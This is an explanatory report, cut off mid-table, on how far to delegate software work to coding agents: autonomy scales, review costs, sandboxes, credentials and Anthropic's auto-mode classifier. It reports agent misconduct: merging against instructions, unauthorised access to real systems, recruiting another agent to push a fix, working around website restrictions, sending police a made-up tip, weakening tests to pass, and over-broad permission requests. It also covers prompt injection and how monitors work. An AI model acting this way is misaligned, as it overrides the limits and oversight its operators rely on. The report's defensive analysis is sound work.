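# How Far to Delegate Software Work to Autonomous Coding Agents

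## What is being delegated, and who wants how much

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. Earlier tools only suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Agents can now write most of the code in many projects. Companies disagree about how much of the remaining work to delegate, especially checking the code and deciding whether to ship it.

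The share of code that agents write depends on what is counted. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to the企业's own figures (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Pull requests are proposed code changes submitted for checking before they join the shared code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Developer surveys give lower shares than Google's. A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found that AI generated 47% of new code (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). Respondents to a survey by Sonar, a code-checking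 company, estimated 42% for 2025, but they also counted code that AI had only "significantly assisted". Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, and none of these figures shows whether a person read the code before it ran.

### The steps of a code change

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects a valid discount code whenever the customer types a space after it. The fix is a few lines of code, but before agents, people took even a fix this small through nine steps.

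The work starts with a request. A customer complains, and someone in support files an issue, an entry in the team's list of bugs and requested features. A product manager used to decide whether the issue deserved an engineer's time, and many issues never got any. Harjot Gill, whose company CodeRabbit sells AI code review, told Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, that this check is gone because anyone can now get from an idea to code.

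The next step is the specification, a statement of what the software should do. Here it might be "Ignore spaces before and after the discount code, keep any inside it, and change nothing else." An engineer would have worked that out alone and probably never written it down, but an agent needs it in writing, or it guesses whatever is missing.

For the writing step, the engineer found the right file, changed the lines and saved the result on a branch, a separate copy of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. The engineer then added a test, a short program that runs the code on a known input, in this case a discount code followed by a space, and compares the result with the right answer. A server ran that test together with all the older ones, a step that was automatic long before agents.

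The engineer then opened a pull request, and a colleague reviewed it by reading the changed lines, asking questions, and either approving the change or sending it back. Review was often the only time a second person had to look at the code. Teams used it to catch mistakes and to keep colleagues informed about how the system was changing. Rachel Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that teams have expected too much of review and used it to solve the wrong problems.

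Merging adds the pull request to the shared code. The author usually did this with one click after approval, but it was still a decision, recorded under that person's name. Release then makes the new version available to customers, within minutes of the merge at some companies and on a schedule at others.

Monitoring begins once the software is running. Engineers watch error counts and read logs, the record a program keeps of what it does. In *The Questions Are the Job*, Allen Hutchison (2026), a co-founder of the start-up Vycari, describes a problem he caught this way. He had an agent write a small program that copies saved articles into a reading app. To avoid duplicates, the program first fetched everything already in the app, including the news feeds. It paged through 103,819 feed documents and never reached the end. Hutchison noticed because he was reading the logs and knew roughly how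 big his library was. He writes that a test would not have found anything wrong with the code. In *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?*, Laycock (2026) similarly writes that experienced developers are cautious about agents because they know that building something is not the same as having it work in production, the live system that customers use.

Repair is the last step. The engineer on call chose a revert, which is a later change that undoes a merged pull request; a rollback, which returns the running system to an earlier version; or a new fix, which had to go through the whole sequence again.

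### Ladders and roles

The best-known description of how far a team has handed these steps over is a scale by the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro, with six levels numbered from zero. Shapiro says in *The Five Levels* that dozens of companies he watched had moved through the same levels, which reminded him of those the US government set out for self-driving cars in 2013. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarises Shapiro's levels in a post also titled *The Five Levels*.

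| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, taking suggestions or pasting snippets from a chatbot |
| 1 | The coding intern | Hands over unimportant snippets and reviews all of them |
| 2 | The junior developer | Programs in a pair with the model and still reviews every line |
| 3 | The developer | Reviews code full-time, while AI generates most of it |
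| 4 | The engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, like a manager; agents do the work |
| 5 | The dark software factory | Supplies specifications to a black box that turns them into software |

The name of the highest level comes from factories where robots work with the lights off. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) places the security company StrongDM at that level.

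*The Six Levels of Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), by the monitoring software company Dash0, describes a similar sequence of levels and claims that no team can skip one. As evidence, it cites more than a dozen sources that independently arrived at about the same levels. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Dash0 says they all used the driving scale as their frame of reference. StrongDM's AI team is also a possible counterexample, since it decided in the first hour of its first day to write no code by hand.

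A different scheme classifies agents by the role that is left to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they name five roles. Applied to the discount code, these would look as follows:

- Operator: the engineer plans and does the work, and calls on the agent for help with a particular line.
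- Collaborator: both plan and both work. The agent might write the fix while the engineer writes the test, and the engineer can take over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the engineer for knowledge or preferences, such as whether any real discount codes contain spaces.
- Approver: the agent turns to the engineer only when it is stuck, lacks a password, or has reached an action that needs a sign-off.
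- Observer: the engineer can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence.

Feng and colleagues treat the choice among these roles as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. They also warn that users in the approver role who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever the agent proposes without checking it.

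Both schemes end in a single number, which leaves out much of the detail. Automation researchers encountered this problem decades ago. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and that Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model with types of automation as well as levels. In that model, a machine can be highly automated at gathering information but barely automated at choosing what to do with it.

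In software, at least four choices can vary separately: who writes the code, what an agent may do without asking while it works, who approves the result, and who merges it. Google's 75% figure refers to writing, and engineers there still approve the code. In a November 2026 survey by the trade publication LeadDev, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, as Kerner reports. In those organisations, agents have taken over at least part of the approval, whoever does the merging. Permission to act is also a separate choice, because an agent that cannot merge anything can still wipe a database if it has the password. Feng and colleagues count an AI system as a possible user, so the approver of an agent's work may be another agent.

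### Why review became the bottleneck

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part's share of the total time allows. If a part takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a change takes ten days from request to release, and six of those days are spent writing the code. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the six days shrink to 0.6 and the other four stay the same. The change now takes 4.6 days, so delivery is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, delivery would be only 2.5 times as fast.

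Now suppose that review takes two of the four untouched days. Its share of the total has risen from a fifth to more than two fifths. Dropping it would cut delivery time to 2.6 days, 3.8 times as fast as at the start. That speedup is a large part of the appeal of doing without human reviewers.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but this has not held with agents. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They found that agents raised coding productivity but that the gain did not fully carry through to software output. They trace the loss to review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Schwartz (2026), in *926 Steps, Two Lobotomies, and Zero Nudges*, puts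 the result more strongly, giving the figures as 30% more code, 49% longer review times and no additional tickets (items of planned work) closed. In the example above, a 49% rise in review time would raise the total to about 5.6 days and reduce the speed-up to 1.8.

Queues add to this. If a team can review twenty pull requests a day and its agents open forty, a hundred will be waiting for review after five days. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Gill's company sponsored the survey and sells a remedy for the bottleneck, but Chen and Stratton's data are consistent with its results.

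### Three positions

StrongDM's co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, forbids the humans on the company's AI team to write or review code. His reason is that in late 2024 he saw long runs of agent work begin to compound correctness instead of errors. StrongDM's *Factory* reserves human effort for specifying what the software is for and correcting the system that produces it, while automated checks of the software's behaviour replace reading the code. The programmer Steve Yegge (2026), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, also announces the end of human code review, and the chief executive of JetBrains expects manual review to last two more years, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The end of manual code review?*. Manual review was still in use in August 2026, when Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, described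 developers who rely on agents to write and test code but check by hand what reaches production.

Meta, the web-hosting company Vercel, the customer-service software company Intercom and the AI developer Anthropic let changes that look safe go through without human review and have people focus on the rest. At Meta, rapid growth in the volume of code adds to the pressure to automate review. Dash0, which calls this approach selective auto-merge, would still have people review all changes to logins, billing, customer data and database structure indefinitely. Even a small change can be risky, so the three-line discount fix might still need a human reviewer because it is part of the checkout.

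The approach depends on knowing which changes are safe, and the thresholds people cite for this are loose. Under one that Dash0 cites, a part of the system qualifies if people overrode the automatic verdict on fewer than 10% of its last 20 pull requests, which means at most one. Because the sample is so small, even a perfect record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of bad verdicts as high as 14%.

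Hutchison (2026) wants a person to decide on every merge. At Vycari, which has two people, an agent works through the issue list overnight. *The Agent That Never Merges* describes the pipeline, auto-dev, as moving an issue from idea to clarification to plan to implementation, one step at a time. Agents also write most of the issues. An issue belongs on the list if a cheap model could fix it that night without asking anything. Larger features have their own design documents and stay out of the pipeline, and a person builds them with an agent. In the pipeline, the agent picks the oldest ready issue, writes the change and opens a pull request. Greptile, a commercial AI reviewer, comments on it, and the agent works through the comments. In the morning Hutchison finds a queue of changes with passing tests and top marks from Greptile, and decides whether each is good enough to ship.

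An exception to the rule is an optional plugin in the same toolkit that merges small updates to dependencies (the outside code a project relies on) once all checks pass, according to VibeIndex's *allenhutchison/maintainerd*.

Hutchison decides on every change, but he is open about not fully understanding each one. He reads every line when an agent touches the core of the product. When an agent rewrites the styling of a page, he opens the page in a browser and moves on if it looks fine. He has little alternative, given the volume. Two months of work at Vycari produced 1.1 million lines of new code, and at 500 lines an hour, reading all of it once would have taken each founder about eighteen hours a day. Like selective auto-merge, his approach sorts changes by risk, but the risk only determines how closely he looks, and a person still decides on every merge.

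Duncan Grazier, who builds the software product Whelk alone with a team of agents, is stricter. In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) bars agents from merging a change, closing a task, choosing what comes next, answering their own questions or starting a release. The ban on merging began as a sentence in an instruction file. On 24 September an agent merged a change anyway, and four days later Grazier set the server to block agents from merging. Agents also may not propose ways for him to check less, whether through sampling, risk tiers or letting some class of work ship on tests alone. "I am the bottleneck, by design," he writes. He works on one branch at a time and keeps each under 1,500 hand-written lines. When the queue grows long, he concludes that the pieces of work were too large.

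## Controls on the quality of code and controls on what an agent may do

When Grazier set his server to block agents from merging, he limited what an agent could do but did not change the quality of the code. Tests and reviews can reject bad code, but they cannot stop an agent from deleting a file while it works. Teams can easily treat both kinds of control as a single question of whether the agent is trustworthy, and a team with excellent tests may then feel safe giving the agent its passwords too.

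### A finished change or an action

A quality control checks whether a code change is correct and maintainable. A safety control limits what an agent can do, for example by blocking a command. The two differ in what they inspect, when they act and what happens if they fail.

| | Quality control | Safety control |
|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | A finished code change | An action, such as running a command or sending data |
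| When it acts | Usually between pull request and merge | Before the action takes effect |
| If it fails | A revert or rollback usually repairs the software | The damage may be permanent |
| Examples | Tests, code review, scans for known flaws | Sandboxes, restricted credentials, blocked commands |

The last difference has exceptions. Reverting a change restores the code but doesn't undo what the code did in the meantime. If a faulty discount fix charges 3,000 customers twice, the revert stops the overcharging, but the shop still owes refunds. If the fix publishes the customers' addresses, reverting it can't make them private again. Conversely, a revert can't help when an agent wipes its own working copy, but making a fresh copy takes a minute.

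Neither control can replace the other. Suppose the agent working on the discount code wants to reproduce the bug, finds a password for the shop's database, and deletes some old orders to get a clean start, but the database turns out to be the live one. The orders are gone before there is a pull request for anyone to review. Clauday's *Anthropic's OpenClaw Filter Burns Real Quota* mentions in passing that the coding tool Cursor deleted a production database on April 23. That is thin evidence for the particular case, but the argument depends only on an agent having a password it shouldn't have.

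Now suppose the agent has no such password and works in complete isolation. It fixes the bug but, to help with debugging, also makes the checkout log each customer's card number. Every test passes because the tests check prices but not logs. The agent took no forbidden action, since it edited a file it was supposed to edit. The harm begins when the shop runs the code.

More tests would help only if someone independent of the agent thought of them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that a passing test suite gives no independent assurance when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. An agent that misunderstood the request will write tests that confirm the misunderstanding. The flaw may also be deliberate. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic lists hiding a code change among the failures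 that developers should learn to measure.

### Sandboxes, credentials and identity

By default, an agent on a programmer's laptop can do whatever the programmer can do. OWASP notes that many developers turn on automatic approval and let agents run with the developer's full permissions. An attacker who takes control of such an agent gains as much as they would by taking over the whole computer.

A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach, takes away most of that power. It is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the team can throw away and rebuild. The agent can delete everything inside the sandbox without affecting anything outside it. But the sandbox does not protect outside systems if it contains the credentials for them. An agent that has the password to the live database can still delete its data.

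Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program into other systems. OWASP recommends giving an agent credentials that expire quickly and cover only its current task. For the discount fix, the agent needs to read the checkout's code and save its work to one branch. It doesn't need to read or delete customer records.

Network limits reduce the harm from prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Coding agents read a lot of material that strangers can write, including bug reports, documentation and web pages. An allowlist restricts the agent's machine to a short list of network destinations. A hidden instruction may still mislead the agent, but the agent will have far fewer places to send whatever it collects.

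Agents also need their own accounts. If an agent borrows a programmer's account, everything it does appears in the records under the programmer's name, and nobody can cut off the agent without locking out the programmer. If two agents share an account, each also gets every permission the other needs.

All of these limits must be enforced outside the model. Instructions to the agent are not enough, as Grazier found when an agent merged code despite being told not to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious case. In four security evaluations, the testers told Claude, the company's AI model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A setup error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Whoever wrote the instruction presumably believed it, but no technical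 barrier kept Claude off the internet.

Anthropic also took a long time to find the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

Real sandboxes have setup errors too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking through the boundary in evaluations run inside the company's sandbox tooling. It also reports that models used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

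### Human review and when it pays

Human review is the most important of the controls that both check the quality of code and limit what an agent may do. A reviewer checks the quality of a change by reading it. If the server blocks every merge that lacks the reviewer's approval, review also prevents the agent from merging code on its own. That limit holds even when the reviewer reviews the change poorly, since the agent still cannot ship code while everyone is asleep.

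Tests check the quality of code, and they also restrict what an agent may do if the server blocks merges until they pass. This restriction is weak if the agent can edit the tests. OWASP warns that agents sometimes get a passing result by deleting or weakening tests, and it advises teams to flag any pull request that removes one. A staged release, which gives a new version to perhaps 1% of customers first, also serves as both kinds of control because it tests the code in real use and limits the damage if the code is bad.

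A company that drops human review therefore has to replace both a way of finding bugs and a person who can refuse a merge. Even if an automatic reviewer finds as many bugs as a person does, the company might still have nobody outside the agents who can stop a change from being merged.

Whether the reading itself is worth the money is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a change contains a harmful flaw, d the chance that review catches the flaw, L the loss if it gets through, and c the cost of the review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the team pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L to the flaws that the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper choice when

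p × d × L > c

A change to the colour of a button might, on made-up but plausible figures, have a 0.4% chance of a harmful flaw that would cost $500, and review might catch 30% of such flaws. Review would then save an expected 0.004 × 0.3 × $500, or $0.60, but would take a quarter of an hour of an engineer's time, which costs $25. The possible loss would have to exceed about $20,800 for review to save more than it cost.

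The result is very different for a change to authentication, the code that checks who is logging in. If the change has a 2% chance of containing a harmful flaw, review has the same 30% chance of catching it, and the flaw would cause a $200,000 loss, then review saves $1,200 on average. At $100 an hour, the team could spend up to twelve hours on review before it cost more than it saved.

The value of p should be the chance that a flaw remains after the cheaper checks have run. If an automatic reviewer removes four-fifths of the authentication flaws, p falls to 0.4% and a human review is worth $240. If it removes 98%, a human review is worth $24, which is less than the $25 it costs. Even $24 is probably too high, because the remaining flaws are harder to see and d probably falls as well. Good automatic review therefore weakens the case for routine human review much faster than it reduces the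 danger.

All of this depends on numbers that few teams have. Meta estimates something like p with a risk score, but d varies with how tired the reviewer is and how long the queue is. Companies can easily understate L by counting only their own losses and not their customers'.

### Dials and brakes

The rule compares averages, which makes sense for losses a company can absorb many times over, but not for permanent ones. A shop that loses $500 to a bad button twice a month, for example, can budget for that.

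Suppose an agent maintains a company's database, and each task carries a one-in-a-million chance of permanently destroying the data, at a cost of $10 million. The expected loss is $10 per task, less than the $50 of an engineer's time that each task saves. At 200,000 tasks a year, however, the company has about an 18% chance of losing its data within a year and a 63% chance within five. If the loss bankrupts the company, it can't recover the money through savings on later tasks, even though the arrangement is profitable on average.

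The company could not have confirmed the one-in-a-million figure either. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, it would need about three million tasks without a failure, which is fifteen years of work. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake in many places at once.

A better model or a more careful reviewer makes data loss less likely. A hard limit, such as a credential that cannot delete the data, stops the agent from causing the loss however badly it reasons. Backups that the agent cannot reach are nearly as good, because they make the loss temporary. Hard limits can fail through setup errors, as Anthropic's did, but an engineer can check for that in five minutes by trying the forbidden command with the agent's own credential and seeing whether the system refuses it.

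Shapiro's levels of autonomy and the roles that Feng and colleagues define describe how much an agent does before anyone looks, which a team decides in advance. Limits of this kind instead stop a particular act at the moment it would happen. Choosing a lower level of autonomy does not supply such limits. For example, an engineer who approves every merge cannot stop a command that ran an hour before the pull request. A team can also run its agents unattended, near the highest level of autonomy, and still have good limits on what they may do.

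After its security incidents, Anthropic built a control of this kind for its testing environments. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, monitors for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic reports that when the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The automatic checks that now replace some permission prompts in everyday coding use the same principle. A classifier is a weaker control than withholding a permission, because it has to recognise an unacceptable action before it can block it, but it can cover actions that nobody thought to forbid.

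### How Anthropic combines them

Anthropic has to apply both kinds of control at scale. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, an August 2026 account by Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges and that an internal agent merges more than half of all code. Engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Clinton names three threats the pipeline has to withstand: a hijacked agent that introduces a malicious change, poisoned outside code that an agent trusts, and a larger number of ordinary security bugs.

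Anthropic sorts its code by risk. Some codebases require strict human approval, and Clinton says the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Elsewhere, several review agents read each pull request, each with a narrow job and access to notes on past incidents. To reduce false alarms, they must write a proof that each finding is valid. Conventional scanning tools run alongside them. Further tests check rules that must never be broken, such as the rule that one user cannot read another user's data, and these tests can send a change to a person for review.

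Clinton prefers several narrow reviewers to one general reviewer partly because they "do not share biases and blindspots". This claim is the one in the account most open to doubt. If three reviewers each miss 30% of flaws, only 2.7% of flaws get past all three when their misses are independent, but 30% do when they always miss the same ones. Separate instructions and memories tend to make the misses more independent, but reviewers built on the same model, which also wrote most of the code, tend to miss the same flaws. Clinton doesn't report how much the misses of Anthropic's reviewers overlap.

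Anthropic starts new review agents in what it calls shadow mode, where a person has to approve their comments until the agents have earned trust. Its security team also tries to get malicious changes past them. Once an agent can approve changes, Anthropic logs each approval with the reasons for it, and people re-read a sample weighted towards risky code.

Sampling is better at finding recurring faults than single mistakes. Clinton doesn't give the share of approvals that people re-read, but suppose it is 5%. A single bad approval then has a 95% chance of being missed, while a fault that recurs in sixty approvals has about a 95% chance of turning up at least once. The reviewer still finds it only after the agent has approved the change, so sampling does more to improve the reviewing system than to protect any one merge.

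Clinton reports encouraging but indirect results. The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic also estimates that its automatic reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. That is a useful number, but the company made the estimate when it already knew what had caused the failures.

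Clinton also writes that human engineers own "final approval", which is hard to reconcile with reserving human review for critical code. The two statements are consistent only if engineers can approve a change without reading it, by being accountable for a system whose decisions are logged and sampled. OWASP rules out such approval in its guidance, which says that teams should not deploy AI-generated code that no human has reviewed or accept an AI's approval as a substitute.

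For safety, Anthropic moved programming from laptops to remote virtual machines, where agents can contact only approved destinations. Each agent gets a single-purpose identity with only the permissions its job requires. Every tool call, automatic approval and message between agents goes into the company's security monitoring system. The security team treats the agents as a new type of insider threat.

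This description of the design comes from Anthropic's own security team, and Anthropic sells the agents. Practice has not always matched the design. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk report the company published in August 2026, lists "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources" among its topics.

### The agent that asked another agent

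When an alarm goes off at Anthropic, an incident-response agent reads the production logs, works out the cause, writes a report of what happened and sometimes drafts a fix. It cannot release the fix, because its account can only read production logs, write new documents and post in company channels.

After an upgrade to its underlying model, the agent used the company's Slack to ask another instance of Claude, which could write code, to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this. A human review gate caught the request, as Anthropic had intended.

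The agent had stayed within its permissions, which included posting in company channels. Anthropic had underestimated how much the agent could do with that permission once other agents were reading the channels. In effect, an agent can do whatever it has permission to do, plus whatever any agent it can contact will do for it. Clinton's lesson is that a company should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on the model's instructions or on what people believe it can do. The upgrade illustrates this, because the agent behaved in new ways after it even though its permissions hadn't changed.

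Security engineers have long called this weakness the "confused deputy", meaning that a program with more authority uses it on behalf of someone with less. OWASP recommends that agents treat each other's output as untrusted, and that an agent handing over part of a task not pass on all its permissions. Messages between agents are now normal at Anthropic, which did not forbid them, and Clinton advises keeping them in the channels that people use.

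Human review, a control on code quality, stopped the request and so also limited what the agents could do to the running system. Clinton doesn't say that the fix was bad, and it may have been good. Had it belonged to a part of the code where agents can approve and merge changes, presumably no person would have been there to stop it. Before a company widens automatic approval, it should therefore check which of its safety controls consist only of human review.

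### When an agent meets a restriction

The incident-response agent bypassed a limit to finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The company groups the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, obtaining data that required an access token or a fee, and bypassing limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

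Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of this as persistence. When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Persistence is most of what makes a coding agent useful, since one that gave up at the first error message would rarely finish a task. But an error message and a refusal of access can look much alike to an agent, so an agent in the habit of trying another way may do so in both cases.

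In the case that drew the most attention, the agent did not have to get past any barrier. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a tip it had made up. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. A list of prohibitions permits anything its writer did not foresee, whereas an allowlist that left out forms would have blocked the tip even if nobody had foreseen it.

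Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than its earlier security incidents. Many came from evaluations, and the evidence concerns the models' general behaviour rather than their use in a software pipeline. It is harder to establish how often this happens. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, records that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of its responses. At that rate, a company whose agents produce a million responses a day could still see up to a hundred cases daily.

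The company responded mainly by limiting what its agents can do. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and it is moving internal agents onto centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment. It also acknowledged that training a model to behave well is not yet enough by itself, at least in the short term. When Anthropic tested new tooling on the described cases, it blocked all of them, which is reassuring but weaker evidence that it would block new ones. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said that it underlined the need for independent verification. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the episodes prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems.

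### When the code is itself a safety control

A good objection to this distinction is that sandboxes, allowlists and permissions are made of code and settings files. Teams often keep those files with the rest of their software, where an agent can propose changes to them. Suppose a pull request adds one line to the network allowlist so that a test can download a file. A reviewer who approves it has judged a finished change, which is quality control. But once it merges, every agent in the company can reach a new destination, so it seems arbitrary to call the approval a check on code and not a decision about what agents may do.

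The same goes for the instruction files that agents read at the start of each task. At Anthropic, when an agent discovers a new type of bug, the relevant file changes to help prevent it in future code. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, but it lets one agent's finding influence all the others, and Clinton doesn't say who approves the edits. OWASP wants teams to treat such files as security-critical and not to let an agent change its own without a developer's explicit approval.

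Build scripts strengthen the objection because they run automatically when a server assembles or tests the software, often with more access than the agent had. If the server runs them on a pull request before anyone has approved it, the proposed change is already an action, and a review before merging comes too late to prevent it.

The distinction therefore separates two questions about the same file, whether a change is correct and who has the power to put it into effect, rather than sorting files into two groups. Showing that a change to the allowlist is correct does not settle who can apply it, because an agent might write a flawless line that opens a connection it should never have had.

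The cost rule supports the same conclusion. The loss from a bad line in an allowlist includes any harm agents might later do because of it, so L is large even when the change is tiny and p is small. A team that sorts changes by size, or by how often similar ones have caused bugs, will wrongly class this one as low-risk. OWASP recommends naming the sensitive files and requiring particular reviewers for each. For build scripts, the server can run unapproved changes in a separate sandbox that contains no passwords.

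The rule on who must approve changes to the rules still needs protection. If it is in a file that agents can edit and merge, an agent could remove it through the ordinary process while passing every test. At least one control must therefore be impossible to change from any account that an agent can use or whose owner it can persuade. Grazier's block on merging, for example, works only as long as no agent can log in as the server's administrator.

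## Approving an agent's actions: human prompts compared with an automatic check

Hard limits such as restricted credentials suit actions that an agent should never take, but many other actions are harmless in one situation and destructive in another. An agent fixing the discount code might delete a folder it just created, or one that holds the only copy of the shop's product photos, and the two commands would look almost the same. For these cases, makers of coding agents first relied on permission prompts, which ask a person to approve one action before it runs.

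### Why people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). That could mean hundreds of prompts a day, most of them for routine steps such as running the tests. After enough prompts, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue.

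Users also find ways to stop the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. In a pre-screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and three said they read the prompts carefully.

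*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge it (a few reports fall into both groups). A prompt that shows only a script's name, for example, is of little use because the user has to approve the script without seeing what it contains.

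Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may be right, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. A plan describes in plain words what the agent intends to do, and users often reject one just to ask for a change. A high approval rate could also come from careful review, because if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Testing whether people read the prompts requires showing them a dangerous command.

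### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 to replace most approval prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The first tier runs without any check and includes actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's rules allow. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules, such as one that permits everything run through Python, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would run unchecked.

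Edits to files inside the project are the second tier and also go ahead unchecked. The user can review and undo them later because the project keeps a history of its files. Code review must then catch agents that do more than the user asked while staying inside the permitted workspace, which is a common complaint. Several participants described such agents in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions.

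Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier that works in two stages. The first stage quickly allows or blocks the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons step by step about the same action and can allow it.

The classifier checks the action against more than twenty default rules and the user's request. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it, so "clean up my branches" is not permission to delete a batch of them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

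For the discount code, the agent could read and edit the checkout's files without a check by the classifier. The classifier would check the command to run the tests, and would normally allow it at the first stage. If the agent then tried to install the new version on the live site without being told to, the classifier should block it.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. The most doubtful cases go back to the user, whose inattention to prompts was the original problem, although a prompt that follows several blocks is unusual enough to notice.

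### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Inside the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked. The second reason is an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared system for a test copy. The agent in the earlier example, which found a password and used it to delete live orders, was both overeager and mistaken.

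The third cause is prompt injection, and the fourth is a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic said in March that it had not seen the fourth in practice. It tuned the classifier to the first two causes because it had real examples of them. A separate scanner also guards against prompt injection by checking what the agent reads and attaching a warning to suspicious material. The classifier doesn't need to identify which cause is behind an action, because blocking the action prevents its damage in all four cases.

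### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions, and reported the first stage alone as well as both stages together.

| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
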